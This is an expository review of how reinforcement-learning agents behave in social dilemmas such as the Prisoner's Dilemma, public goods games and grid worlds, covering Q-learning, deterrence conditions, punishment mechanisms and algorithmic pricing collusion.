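# Signalling and punishment among reinforcement learning agents in social dilemmas

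## Repeated social dilemmas and agents that learn from reward

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect. When fishing crews share one stock, for example, each crew earns more by taking more, but the stock collapses if every crew does so. Since the 1990s, researchers have placed simulated agents, programs that choose actions and receive numerical rewards for them, in social dilemmas to see whether the agents learn to cooperate. The simplest ones mostly learn to defect. Much of the research therefore gives agents the power to punish one another, ways to signal that they will punish, and beliefs about who cooperates, who defects and who punishes.

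### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. "Punishment" here means only a poor outcome, not an act by one player against another. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. The table gives one player's payoffs in a typical example.

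| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is better either way, so two players who each follow their own interest end with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here (6 > 4), so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.

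The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n agents starts a round with an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by a factor r and divide the result equally among all n agents, whatever each put in. Agent i therefore earns

e − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

and the game is a social dilemma when 1 < r < n. Each unit in the pool then returns r/n, less than one unit, to the agent who gave it, but r, more than one unit, to the group. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, use this game with five language-model agents who receive ten points each, and in one of their settings r/n is 0.5, which makes r equal to 2.5. Leave aside the fines and bribes that they add. If all five contribute everything, the pool of 50 grows to 125 and each agent ends with 25. If one agent keeps its ten points, the pool of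 40 grows to 100 and pays 20 to everyone, so the free rider ends with 30 and the others with 20. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 10. Punishment can change these payoffs, but the bare games have no room for it.

Repetition changes the reasoning because a player's next move can depend on what the partner did last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. John Nash, commenting on their draft, described a strategy now called grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever. If another round follows each one with probability γ, steady cooperation against grim trigger earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 4 once and 1 in each later round, for an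 expected total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever γ is 1/3 or more. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and this calculation doesn't show which of the two a pair of learning agents will reach.

### Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right; it tries actions, receives rewards and comes to favour what has paid. Much of the theory on social dilemmas uses one method, Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The number estimates the total reward to expect from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. After each action the agent revises a single entry, by a rule that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, set out as follows:

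Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The first term is the old estimate, and the bracket is the new evidence. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new evidence changes the estimate. The bracket contains the reward just received and the value of the best action available in the next state s′, which is the agent's current estimate of future rewards. The discount factor γ scales that estimate down. At γ = 0 only the current round counts, and near 1 later rewards count almost as much as present ones. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random so that it can learn the rewards of actions it would otherwise neglect.

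The modeller chooses what counts as a state. A memoryless learner has no states and keeps one value per action. Other learners condition their actions on the previous round's moves or on an image of their surroundings. For images, a neural network replaces the table.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

The simplest way to use Q-learning with several agents is to give each its own copy, which makes each an independent learner. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) defines an independent learner as an agent that treats every other agent as part of the environment and learns only from its own observations.

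Two memoryless independent learners, A and B, play the game above with α = 0.5 and, to simplify the arithmetic, γ = 0. Both start with a value of 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, so each cooperates unless it is exploring. In round 1, A explores and defects.

| Round | Moves (A, B) | Rewards (A, B) | A's values for C and D | B's values for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2.00, 1.50 | 2.00, 1.50 |
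| 1 | D, C | 4, 0 | 2.00, 2.75 | 1.00, 1.50 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 2.00, 1.88 | 1.00, 1.25 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 4 | 1.00, 1.88 | 1.00, 2.63 |

When A tries defecting while B cooperates, A receives 4, which raises its value for defection to 2.75. B receives 0, which halves its value for cooperation. Both now prefer to defect. After one round of mutual defection, A tries cooperating again, but B defects, so A receives 0 and returns to defecting. From then on, each round of mutual defection gives both agents 1, which moves their value for defection down towards 1 but never below it. An agent that tries cooperating alone receives 0 and lowers its value for cooperation further.

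Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, calls such a situation a Q-trap. The agents escape only if both experiment with cooperation at the same time. If ε is 0.1, each cooperates by chance in one round out of twenty, so both do so together only about once in 400 rounds. They fall back into the trap more easily. Once they have settled into cooperation, with values near 3 for C and 1 for D, two experiments with defection by the same agent raise its value for D to 2.5 and then to 3.25, which is normally enough to start the return to mutual defection. An agent makes two such experiments every forty rounds on average.

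These figures are for one choice of α and γ, but the direction of the result holds for memoryless learners in general. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that when exploration continues at a very low rate, memoryless agents spend practically all their time in the long run at the Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. In their simulations, the time needed to reach it grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor, because the update credits any action the agent has just tried, even a bad one, with the value of a good future. A simulation that stops early may therefore show cooperation that would not have lasted.

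The table also shows a problem that is not limited to this game. A's reward for defecting fell from 4 in round 1 to 1 in round 2 because B's behaviour had changed, although the rules had not. As each agent learns, it changes the rewards that the other's actions bring, so each is learning about a changing environment. This is called non-stationarity. The proofs that Q-learning converges for a single agent assume that the agent's environment follows fixed rules, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, warns that independent learners may fail to converge, although they often perform acceptably in practice. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) connects this problem with the pull towards defection. A learner that treats the others' present behaviour as permanent learns only that defecting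 brings a higher reward against it, and early in training the others behave so erratically that their moves reveal little about the strategies they will settle on.

Training on reward also undermines cooperation in larger models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open-source language models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves renamed A and B, and on two games about dividing goods. They used a standard method that adjusts the model's policy directly, without a Q-table. The models initially tended to cooperate, but training lowered their average rewards to the level of greedy play in all three games.

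A Q-learner can make its cooperation conditional, however, if its state records both players' last moves. It can learn win-stay, lose-shift, for instance, which means cooperating if both players made the same move last time and defecting otherwise. If both players use this strategy, a stray defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that Q-learners can move from always defecting to this strategy if their starting Q-values are optimistic enough. Both players share one Q-table in this set-up, so they are not strictly independent learners.

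Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, drop the shared table and let exploration go on for ever. Their learners never settle, so the authors ask what share of the time each strategy holds. They estimate that win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than constant defection when the discount factor exceeds

2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}

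For the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 with ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.3. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so defection should prevail however patient the agents are, even though win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium of that game for patient players. Raising R to 3.6 and lowering P to 0.4 reduces the threshold to about 0.31. The formula is a heuristic, but it held up well when Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 parameter settings, each for 200 million rounds from ten starting points. Whether independent learners defect thus depends on what they remember and how much cooperation is worth, and a result from one payoff matrix may not hold for another.

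### From a matrix to a grid world

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by choosing a move labelled "cooperate". Outside such games, cooperation is rarely a single move. A crew that spares a fishing ground, for example, does so through hundreds of small decisions. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* by treating cooperation and defection as properties of an agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions.

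Their framework is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all players' actions, and a reward function for each player. A matrix game is the special case with a single state. To decide whether a Markov game is a sequential social dilemma, the researcher labels some policies cooperative and others defecting, has them play whole episodes against each other, and writes the average long-run rewards into the four cells R, S, T and P. The game qualifies if, from some starting state, R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R (called greed) or P > S (called fear), or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

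Leibo and colleagues studied social dilemmas in two grid worlds, using independent learners with neural networks that saw only the part of the map around them. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay, and either can drive the other off for a while with a tagging beam. After 40 million steps of training, agents in worlds with few apples had become aggressive, while those in worlds with many apples mostly left each other alone. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. When the researchers played the trained policies against one another, both worlds produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Wolfpack also produced milder dilemmas.

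Gathering and Wolfpack could therefore look like the same game if compared only by their payoff matrices. But giving the agents larger neural networks made them defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The proposed explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. How hard each policy is to learn affects the outcome, and no choice of T, R, P and S can represent that difficulty.

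This realism requires a judgement about where cooperation begins. Leibo and colleagues had to set thresholds on a continuous measure, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and policies between the thresholds count as neither cooperation nor defection. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) still uses this definition, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates its conditions for players with unequal payoffs. For larger groups, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides sequential dilemmas into public goods dilemmas, where agents must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that all share, and commons dilemmas, where they must avoid using up a shared resource.

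### Learning from reward and copying success

Evolutionary game theory, an older family of models, replaces this kind of learning with a population that has a fixed set of strategies. Strategies that earn more spread through offspring or imitation. In the replicator equation, which describes a large population where anyone may meet anyone, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let x be the share of cooperators in the game above. A cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector 3x + 1, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x), and cooperators die out from any starting mix that contains a defector. For smaller or spatial populations, modellers often use the Fermi rule, under which an agent copies a neighbour with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff minus its own.

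Both kinds of model end in defection here, but their agents learn differently. An imitator has to see what others do and earn, and can only adopt a strategy that another agent already has, whereas a reinforcement learner needs only its own rewards but has to build a strategy from single actions.

Reinforcement learners and evolutionary models can produce very different levels of cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues gave ten Q-learners a reputation system, a public record of conduct, with a rule for assigning good and bad marks that earlier evolutionary work had found effective. When the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost, evolutionary models predict cooperation of 70 per cent or more. The Q-learners did hardly better than under a useless rule, and even at a ratio of ten they reached only about 40 per cent. Learners can also cooperate more readily than evolutionary models predict.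 Zheng and colleagues describe a public goods game on a lattice in which Q-learners who could see their neighbours' moves began to cooperate at a much lower multiplication factor than imitators did. A finding from one type of model is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Human behaviour fits neither type neatly. In the experiments that Zheng and colleagues review, imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of people's strategic choices, and people often respond to what others do without regard to what others earn.

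## What counts as punishment, and when it deters

Punishment is an act that lowers another agent's reward in response to what that agent did. It often lowers the punisher's reward too. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues define this costly kind as "paying a cost for another individual to incur a cost". In Gathering, the grid world with the tagging beam, an agent that tags any rival near the apples lowers that rival's reward but does not punish it, because the tagging doesn't depend on what the rival has done. Tagging only rivals that have taken too many apples would be punishment. The "punishment" payoff P in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not punishment in this sense.

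### Who punishes, and whom

When agent A defects against agent B, punishment is direct if B lowers A's reward and third-party if an uninvolved agent C does. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, draw this distinction for reinforcement learners and distinguish both kinds from institutional punishment, in which a designated punisher, such as a police force, acts for the whole group. Evolutionary models have a related arrangement called pool punishment. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, pool punishers contribute to a common fund in advance, whereas peer punishers give up some of their own payoff when they act against a particular defector.

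Any of these punishers can act justly, by punishing a defector, or unjustly, by punishing a cooperator. Many models allow agents to punish only defectors, which rules out unjust punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi object to this simplification because agents that compete for partners may gain by harming a cooperative rival.

### Withholding cooperation

An agent can also hurt a defector without any special action, by ceasing to cooperate. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, does this. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, its retaliation lowers the partner's payoff by 3 points, from 4 to 1 if the partner defects and from 3 to 0 if the partner cooperates.

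Withheld cooperation therefore fits the definition, but it differs from a dedicated punishing act such as a fine. An agent that retaliates earns 1 point more in that round than it would by cooperating, so its move looks like ordinary defection. Only its behaviour after other histories can show whether it was responding to anything. Imposing a fine, by contrast, usually reduces the punisher's own reward.

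Withholding cooperation also cannot target one member of a group. In the five-agent public goods game with r/n at 0.5, an agent that keeps its ten points to punish a free rider lowers the payoff of the free rider and of each of the three other cooperators by 5 points. A fine would lower only the free rider's payoff. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, gives this as the reason reciprocity can sustain cooperation in pairs but not in larger groups.

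### The deterrence condition

Let g be what an agent gains by defecting, q the probability that someone punishes the defection, and f the reward that the defector then loses. Defecting changes the agent's expected reward by g − qf, so punishment deters it when

qf > g

In the game above, g is 1 whichever move the partner makes, so with a fine of 3, q must exceed 1/3. At q = 1/2, for example, defecting earns an average of 2.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, while cooperating still earns 3 and 0. Cooperating is then better against either move, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

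Roberts derives the same condition for repeated public goods games. In a typical experiment with people, the rules double the contributions and divide them among three players, so a player gains 1/3 of a unit by keeping one unit. A punisher can usually take away three units for each unit it spends. With these values, punishment deters defection if it follows more than one in nine defections. Roberts remarks that experimenters widely use this three-to-one ratio without justifying it.

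The condition takes for granted that cooperators escape punishment. If they suffer the same fine with probability u, what matters is the difference between the two probabilities:

(q − u)f > g

With g = 1 and f = 3, fining half of all defectors and one in five cooperators does not deter defection, because defecting raises the expected fine by only (0.5 − 0.2) × 3 = 0.9, which is less than g.

When several agents can punish, how often each must do so to deter defection depends on whether their fines add up. Suppose four agents observe each defection and each fines the defector with probability p, independently of the others. If every fine counts in full, the expected loss is 4p × 3, and p need only exceed 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent. If the defector can lose at most 3 points in total, the chance that at least one agent punishes, 1 − (1 − p)⁴, must exceed 1/3, so p must exceed about 9.6 per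 cent. With this cap, if all four respond to the same cue and therefore act together or not at all, each must punish more than a third of the time, just as a single punisher would.

Punishment deters less the later it comes. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so the punishment deters it only if the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. Game theorists also require the threat to be credible, meaning that the punisher would not do better by skipping the punishment. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, restate Dilip Abreu's classical result that the loss from punishment must at least equal the gain from deviating at every point in the game, including while a punishment is under way.

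### Why a learner needs more than the inequality

The inequality assumes that the agent knows q and f, but a reinforcement learner has to discover them by defecting and experiencing the consequences. Two punishments with the same expected loss can have very different effects on what it learns.

A memoryless Q-learner plays with partners who always cooperate. Its learning rate is 0.5, its discount factor is 0, and it picks a random action in one round out of ten. It begins with a value of 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it defects. One group imposes a 3-point fine on half of all defections, and another imposes a 30-point fine on one in twenty. The expected fine per defection is 1.5 points in both groups, which is enough to deter defection.

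| | Fine of 3, probability 1/2 | Fine of 30, probability 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defections up to the first fine | 2 | 20 |
| Value of defecting just after that fine | 2.5 | −11 |
| Unpunished defections before defecting looks better again | 1 | 4 |

Under the frequent fine, the learner usually switches to cooperation almost at once. Under the rare, heavy fine it goes on defecting for much longer, and about 13 per cent of such learners will not have been fined at all after forty defections. If a simulation stopped at that point, the punishment would have had no effect on those learners, even though it satisfies the inequality. The heavy fine's effect does last longer. Once the learner cooperates, it defects by chance only about once in twenty rounds, so it takes around eighty rounds to accumulate the four unfined defections that would make it return to defecting. A smaller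 learning rate would change these figures, but the learner would still have to wait for its first fine. In experiments with people, too, frequent small fines have reduced violations more than rare large ones with the same expected cost.

The punisher's own exploration also weakens deterrence. Suppose its policy is to fine every defector and no cooperator, but with probability ε it chooses at random whether to fine. It then fines defectors with probability 1 − ε/2 and cooperators with probability ε/2, a difference of 1 − ε. If the gain from defecting is g = 1 and the fine is f = 3, punishment deters only when ε is below 2/3. Above that, defecting is the better choice, and the learner is right to favour it. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, makes a similar argument about firms that learn to keep prices high. While a rival sets its prices at random, it cannot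 punish a price cut, so keeping prices high cannot be the best response to it.

Agents therefore have to explore long enough to meet the punishment, but not so much that it ceases to depend on what they did.

### Punishment without a punishing action

Many learning agents have no action for punishing, but they change their behaviour after a partner deviates, and the change reduces the partner's reward. Researchers disagree about whether to call this punishment. In the best-known case, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learning agents set prices for competing firms. The firms face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the others, but all earn more if prices stay high (at their customers' expense). The agents learned to charge high prices, which the paper attributes to strategies that punish a price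 cut for a limited time and then gradually return to cooperation.

The evidence comes from a forced-deviation test, in which the researcher stops all learning, makes one agent take an action its policy would not have chosen, and then lets both policies keep running. A careful version compares the result with two counterfactuals, one without the deviation and one in which the partner does not react to it.

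Koulouris and Campajola applied the careful version to trading agents in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (October 2026). Two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both, so they do best together by selling slowly, but each is tempted to sell before the other. The agents learn independently with neural networks, and each sees the price but not the other's trades or holdings. All ten trained pairs ended with lower costs than in the game's Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both agents had sold ten units at every step.

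To find a tempting deviation, the researchers trained new agents against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule, which could not react. The new agents found cheaper ways to sell. The researchers then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of this improved schedule and let it return to its own policy. Its partner sold more in steps 2 to 5 and less later. The extra early sales lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell.

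Koulouris and Campajola set two tests for calling such a response punitive, both adapted from Sivachandran and Paleja.

- The loss from punishment must at least equal the gain from deviating. The gain is the deviator's saving when its partner keeps to the undisturbed schedule. The loss is the extra cost to the deviator when the partner reacts as it has learned to. They correspond to g and f in the deterrence condition, with q equal to 1.
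- The partner's behaviour must change enough to account for that loss. The measure is the share of the partner's stock that it sells at a different time. If it moves five of its 100 units from step 8 to step 2, for instance, the share is 5 per cent. A formula based on the game's price rule gives the minimum share needed.

The response passed both tests in all 10,000 paired cases. But the researchers had reduced random price movements almost to nothing, so the 500 repetitions for each pair and role are nearly identical, and in effect they tested only ten pairs in two roles each. The second test also adds little to the first, because its minimum follows mathematically from the price rule, and a response whose loss covers the gain always meets it.

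It is more informative to compare the partner's response with its cheapest option, because an agent might sell faster after a deviation only to reduce its own costs. Koulouris and Campajola found nearby schedules that would have cost the partner less and hurt the deviator less, so the learned response was not simply the partner's best reply. Imperfect training, rather than punishment, could also explain why the policy missed them. Reacting cost the partner practically nothing on average compared with keeping to its old schedule, whereas in experiments with people, punishers pay to fine others.

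Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, are much more sceptical about the pricing agents. They trained 1,024 pairs in the setting of Calvano and colleagues and reproduced the original pattern. A forced price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But when they forced an agent to raise its price, the rival usually responded with the same sharp cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already reported such price wars after price rises. Cutting prices in response to a rise resembles unjust punishment, since the agent that raised its price had moved towards cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that this does not settle whether the cuts act as a deterrent, because a strategy may punish any departure from an agreed path.

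Their stronger evidence comes from calculating each agent's most profitable plan against its partner's fixed policy, taking every reaction into account. This plan raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The partner's reactions deterred a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy, but not a planned series of moves. The agents had kept their prices high because they stopped exploring before they found the better plan. They also failed to respond to a real threat. When matched with a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77 per cent of them undercut it within four periods and triggered permanent retaliation.

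The pricing and trading results are compatible, since Koulouris and Campajola tested only one forced trade and did not look for the best plan against a partner that reacts. Their agents may be open to the same kind of exploitation. A claim that punishment deters is therefore incomplete without a list of the deviations it covers.

The learning method also matters. Frick used neural-network agents that can choose any price within a range, and found that punishment made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36 per cent of the cases tested. Where prices were high but punishment did not make deviating unprofitable, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a per cent. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studies a market simple enough that the strategies can be read directly, and reports that the most successful Q-learners used win-stay, lose-shift, under which a deviation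 leads to retaliation.

### Punishing policies built by the designer

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by designing the punishment themselves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended tit-for-tat to games in which cooperation takes many small moves. Their agent learns two policies in advance, a cooperative one trained on the sum of both players' rewards and a defecting one trained only on the agent's own reward.

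During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total, the debit, of what its partner gains by cheating. Whenever the partner deviates from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the game with the partner's actual move and with the cooperative move, and adds the difference in the partner's reward to the debit. If the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner's loss exceeds the debit by a chosen factor, and then cooperates again. The deterrence condition is thus part of the program. The debit is g, and the agent adjusts the length of the punishment to make f large enough. In the simple matrix game, a debit of 1 would lead to one round of mutual defection, which lowers the partner's reward by 2.

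Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, a grid world where a player earns a point for picking up any coin, but the partner loses two if the coin is the partner's colour. Two such agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 earned by two unconditional cooperators, while two defectors earned 2. A partner scored 33 points more by cooperating with the agent than by defecting. A version of grim trigger earned only 2 points against a copy of itself. There are many ways to cooperate in Coins, but it treated any move that differed from its own cooperative policy as defection, so it punished cooperators.

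Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired a new selfish learner with each kind of fixed partner. It learned to grab every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected, but it learned to cooperate with the agent that punished. Withholding cooperation can therefore teach a learner to cooperate, at least when the punisher's policy stays fixed and responds reliably to what the learner does. The researchers could not repeat this experiment in their second game, a modified version of the video game Pong, because training was unstable.

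This method requires the agent to see its partner's moves. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, removed that requirement by having the agent use its own reward instead. The agent cooperates while its average reward stays above a threshold and defects otherwise. The threshold lies between the reward it would get with a cooperator and the reward it would get while a defector exploits it, usually close to the cooperative reward. If those rewards are 3 and 0, and the designer allows leniency of a tenth of the gap, the threshold is 2.7.

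They tried this rule in Fishery, where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but any left uncaught swim across, mature and are worth 3 to the other agent. The rule maintained cooperation with cooperative partners and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting the agent using it. It also matched the more elaborate method in the modified Pong, where scoring a point earns 1 and costs the opponent 2.

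Judging a partner by outcomes works poorly when luck has a large effect on rewards. In a riskier version of Pong, a player who is scored on loses 20 points with probability 1/10 instead of 2 points every time. The average loss is unchanged, but a defector can score repeatedly before the other agent loses any points. In games of 1,000 steps, partners of the outcome-based agent earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whereas partners of the agent that judged each move still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating.

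An agent following the rule can also punish a cooperator for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a game in which one player divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an equal split and another that usually gives an unequal one. If the player chooses the first die but it produces an unequal split, an agent that looks only at the outcome counts the player as a defector and punishes it unjustly. People are prone to the same error. In an experiment they cite with this game, subjects' responses depended heavily on how the die fell rather than on which die the player had chosen.

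## Design choices in building a punishing action

Agents can withhold cooperation using the moves they already have, but the modeller has to add a dedicated punishing action, such as a beam that reduces the reward of whoever it hits. Before learning starts, the modeller must decide what a hit does, how much reward the punisher loses, whom the action can reach, and what agents know about one another. These decisions can determine whether agents use the action as punishment.

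Models differ widely in how punishment works. In Gathering, a beam removes a rival for a while. Agents who share an orchard have a similar beam in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The beam in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) sends its target back to a starting point and leaves it unable to act. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a fine instead, and *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) transfers the fine to the punisher.

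Other models differ mainly in how they identify an offender. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), only cooperators can punish, and only defectors can be punished. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents that have eaten a forbidden berry carry a visible mark. Some games with a freezing beam keep a public record of its use. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trained each agent to work out for itself what counts as defection. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gave language-model agents written rules and let them report one another.

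| Decision | Option | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What a hit does | Lowers the target's reward | Hughes and colleagues: by 50 |
| | Freezes the target | *OpenSocialJax*: for 12 steps |
| | Removes the target for a while | Perolat and colleagues: for 25 steps |
| | Removes the target for good | Ye and Steinhardt |
| What it costs the punisher | Only the time spent aiming | Leibo and colleagues |
| | A fee | Hughes and colleagues: 1 per hit |
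| | Nothing, and a successful hit pays | Schmid and colleagues |
| Whom it can hit | Anyone in the beam's path | Perolat and colleagues |
| | One randomly drawn partner | Schmid and colleagues |
| | Only defecting neighbours | Zhao and colleagues |
| What agents see of past conduct | Nothing beyond the current view | Leibo and colleagues |
| | How many neighbours cooperated | Zhao and colleagues |
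| | Everyone's recent rewards | Hughes and colleagues |
| | A mark on violators | *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* |
| Who defines a violation | Nobody | Leibo and colleagues |
| | The modeller | Zhao and colleagues |
| | Each agent, by learning | Tang and colleagues |
| | Written rules, which a second model can check | Ye and Steinhardt |
| Whether a hit also wins resources | Yes, it clears away a competitor | Leibo and colleagues |
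| | Yes, the target pays the punisher | Schmid and colleagues |
| | No | Hughes and colleagues |
| How often agents act at random | Always 1 per cent of the time | Zhao and colleagues |
| | From 100 down to 10 per cent | Perolat and colleagues |
| | From 100 down to 0.01 per cent | Schmid and colleagues |

### A beam that removes rivals

In Gathering, an agent that hits its rival twice removes it from the map for a set number of steps. The hit itself changes neither agent's reward, but the shooter then has all the apples to itself until the rival returns. Suppose two agents equally share a supply of one apple every five steps. If one removes the other for 25 steps, it gains 2.5 extra apples, which may be worth the time spent aiming. If apples grow back faster than a single agent can pick them, the shooter gains nothing by removing its rival.

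Leibo and colleagues found that agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents with a higher discount factor also fired more, because the benefit of a hit comes later, but even they did not fire at each other when apples were very plentiful.

The beam is a way to compete for apples, not a means of enforcement. Apples return after a fixed delay no matter how many the agents pick, so there is no overharvesting to deter. The agents' networks also receive only the current image, so an agent could hardly punish a rival for something it did earlier. Leibo and colleagues classify frequent firing as defection.

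Perolat and colleagues kept the beam but made overharvesting possible. In their orchard, an empty spot regrows an apple with a probability of 10 per cent per step if more than four apples remain nearby, 1 per cent if one or two remain, and zero if none do. Training went through three phases:

- For about 900 episodes, the agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped choosing it. They were still slow pickers, and apples stayed plentiful.
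- They then became so efficient that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- From about episode 1,500, they discovered that tagging a rival leaves more apples for the shooter. They did this first when apples were scarce and later when they were not. Tagging kept increasing, but the total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

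In the last phase, the orchard recovered as tagging increased. Perolat and colleagues attribute this to more agents being in time-out, which left fewer to pick apples. The effect resembles enforcement, but it doesn't require any agent to have learned restraint, and even tagging a frugal neighbour reduces picking. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

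In a further experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. That agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the remaining map. When all the agents could tag, walls that made a territory easier to defend led to greater inequality. Late in training, an agent did better by tagging regardless of what the others did, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained.

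Exploration makes agents fire the beam at random as well as deliberately. In both games, agents still pick a random action in one step out of ten at the end of training, and the beam is one of eight actions. An agent that never chooses to fire therefore still fires about once every 80 steps, regardless of who is in the way.

Removal has another drawback when cooperation means doing work, because an absent agent cannot do any. CleanUp-Lite, a small grid world from *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, has two agents, a zap whose effect lasts five rounds, and apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. One agent switched to a hostile policy whenever its partner, a standard learner, seemed to defect. It attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents played each other. The partner cleaned more, but the pair's total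 reward was 16, compared with 18 when the agent cooperated unconditionally. With only five runs and a wide spread, that difference could be chance, but the zapping brought no visible advantage over unconditional cooperation.

### A beam that imposes a fine

Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out with a fine in two five-agent games. Harvest is a version of the orchard in which apples need other apples nearby to regrow. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. A hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and an apple is worth 1. A hit doesn't remove the target from play, so an agent has no reason to fire just to get more apples. By the condition qf > g, the fine would deter an overharvester if it were imposed for more than one in fifty of the extra apples the agent takes.

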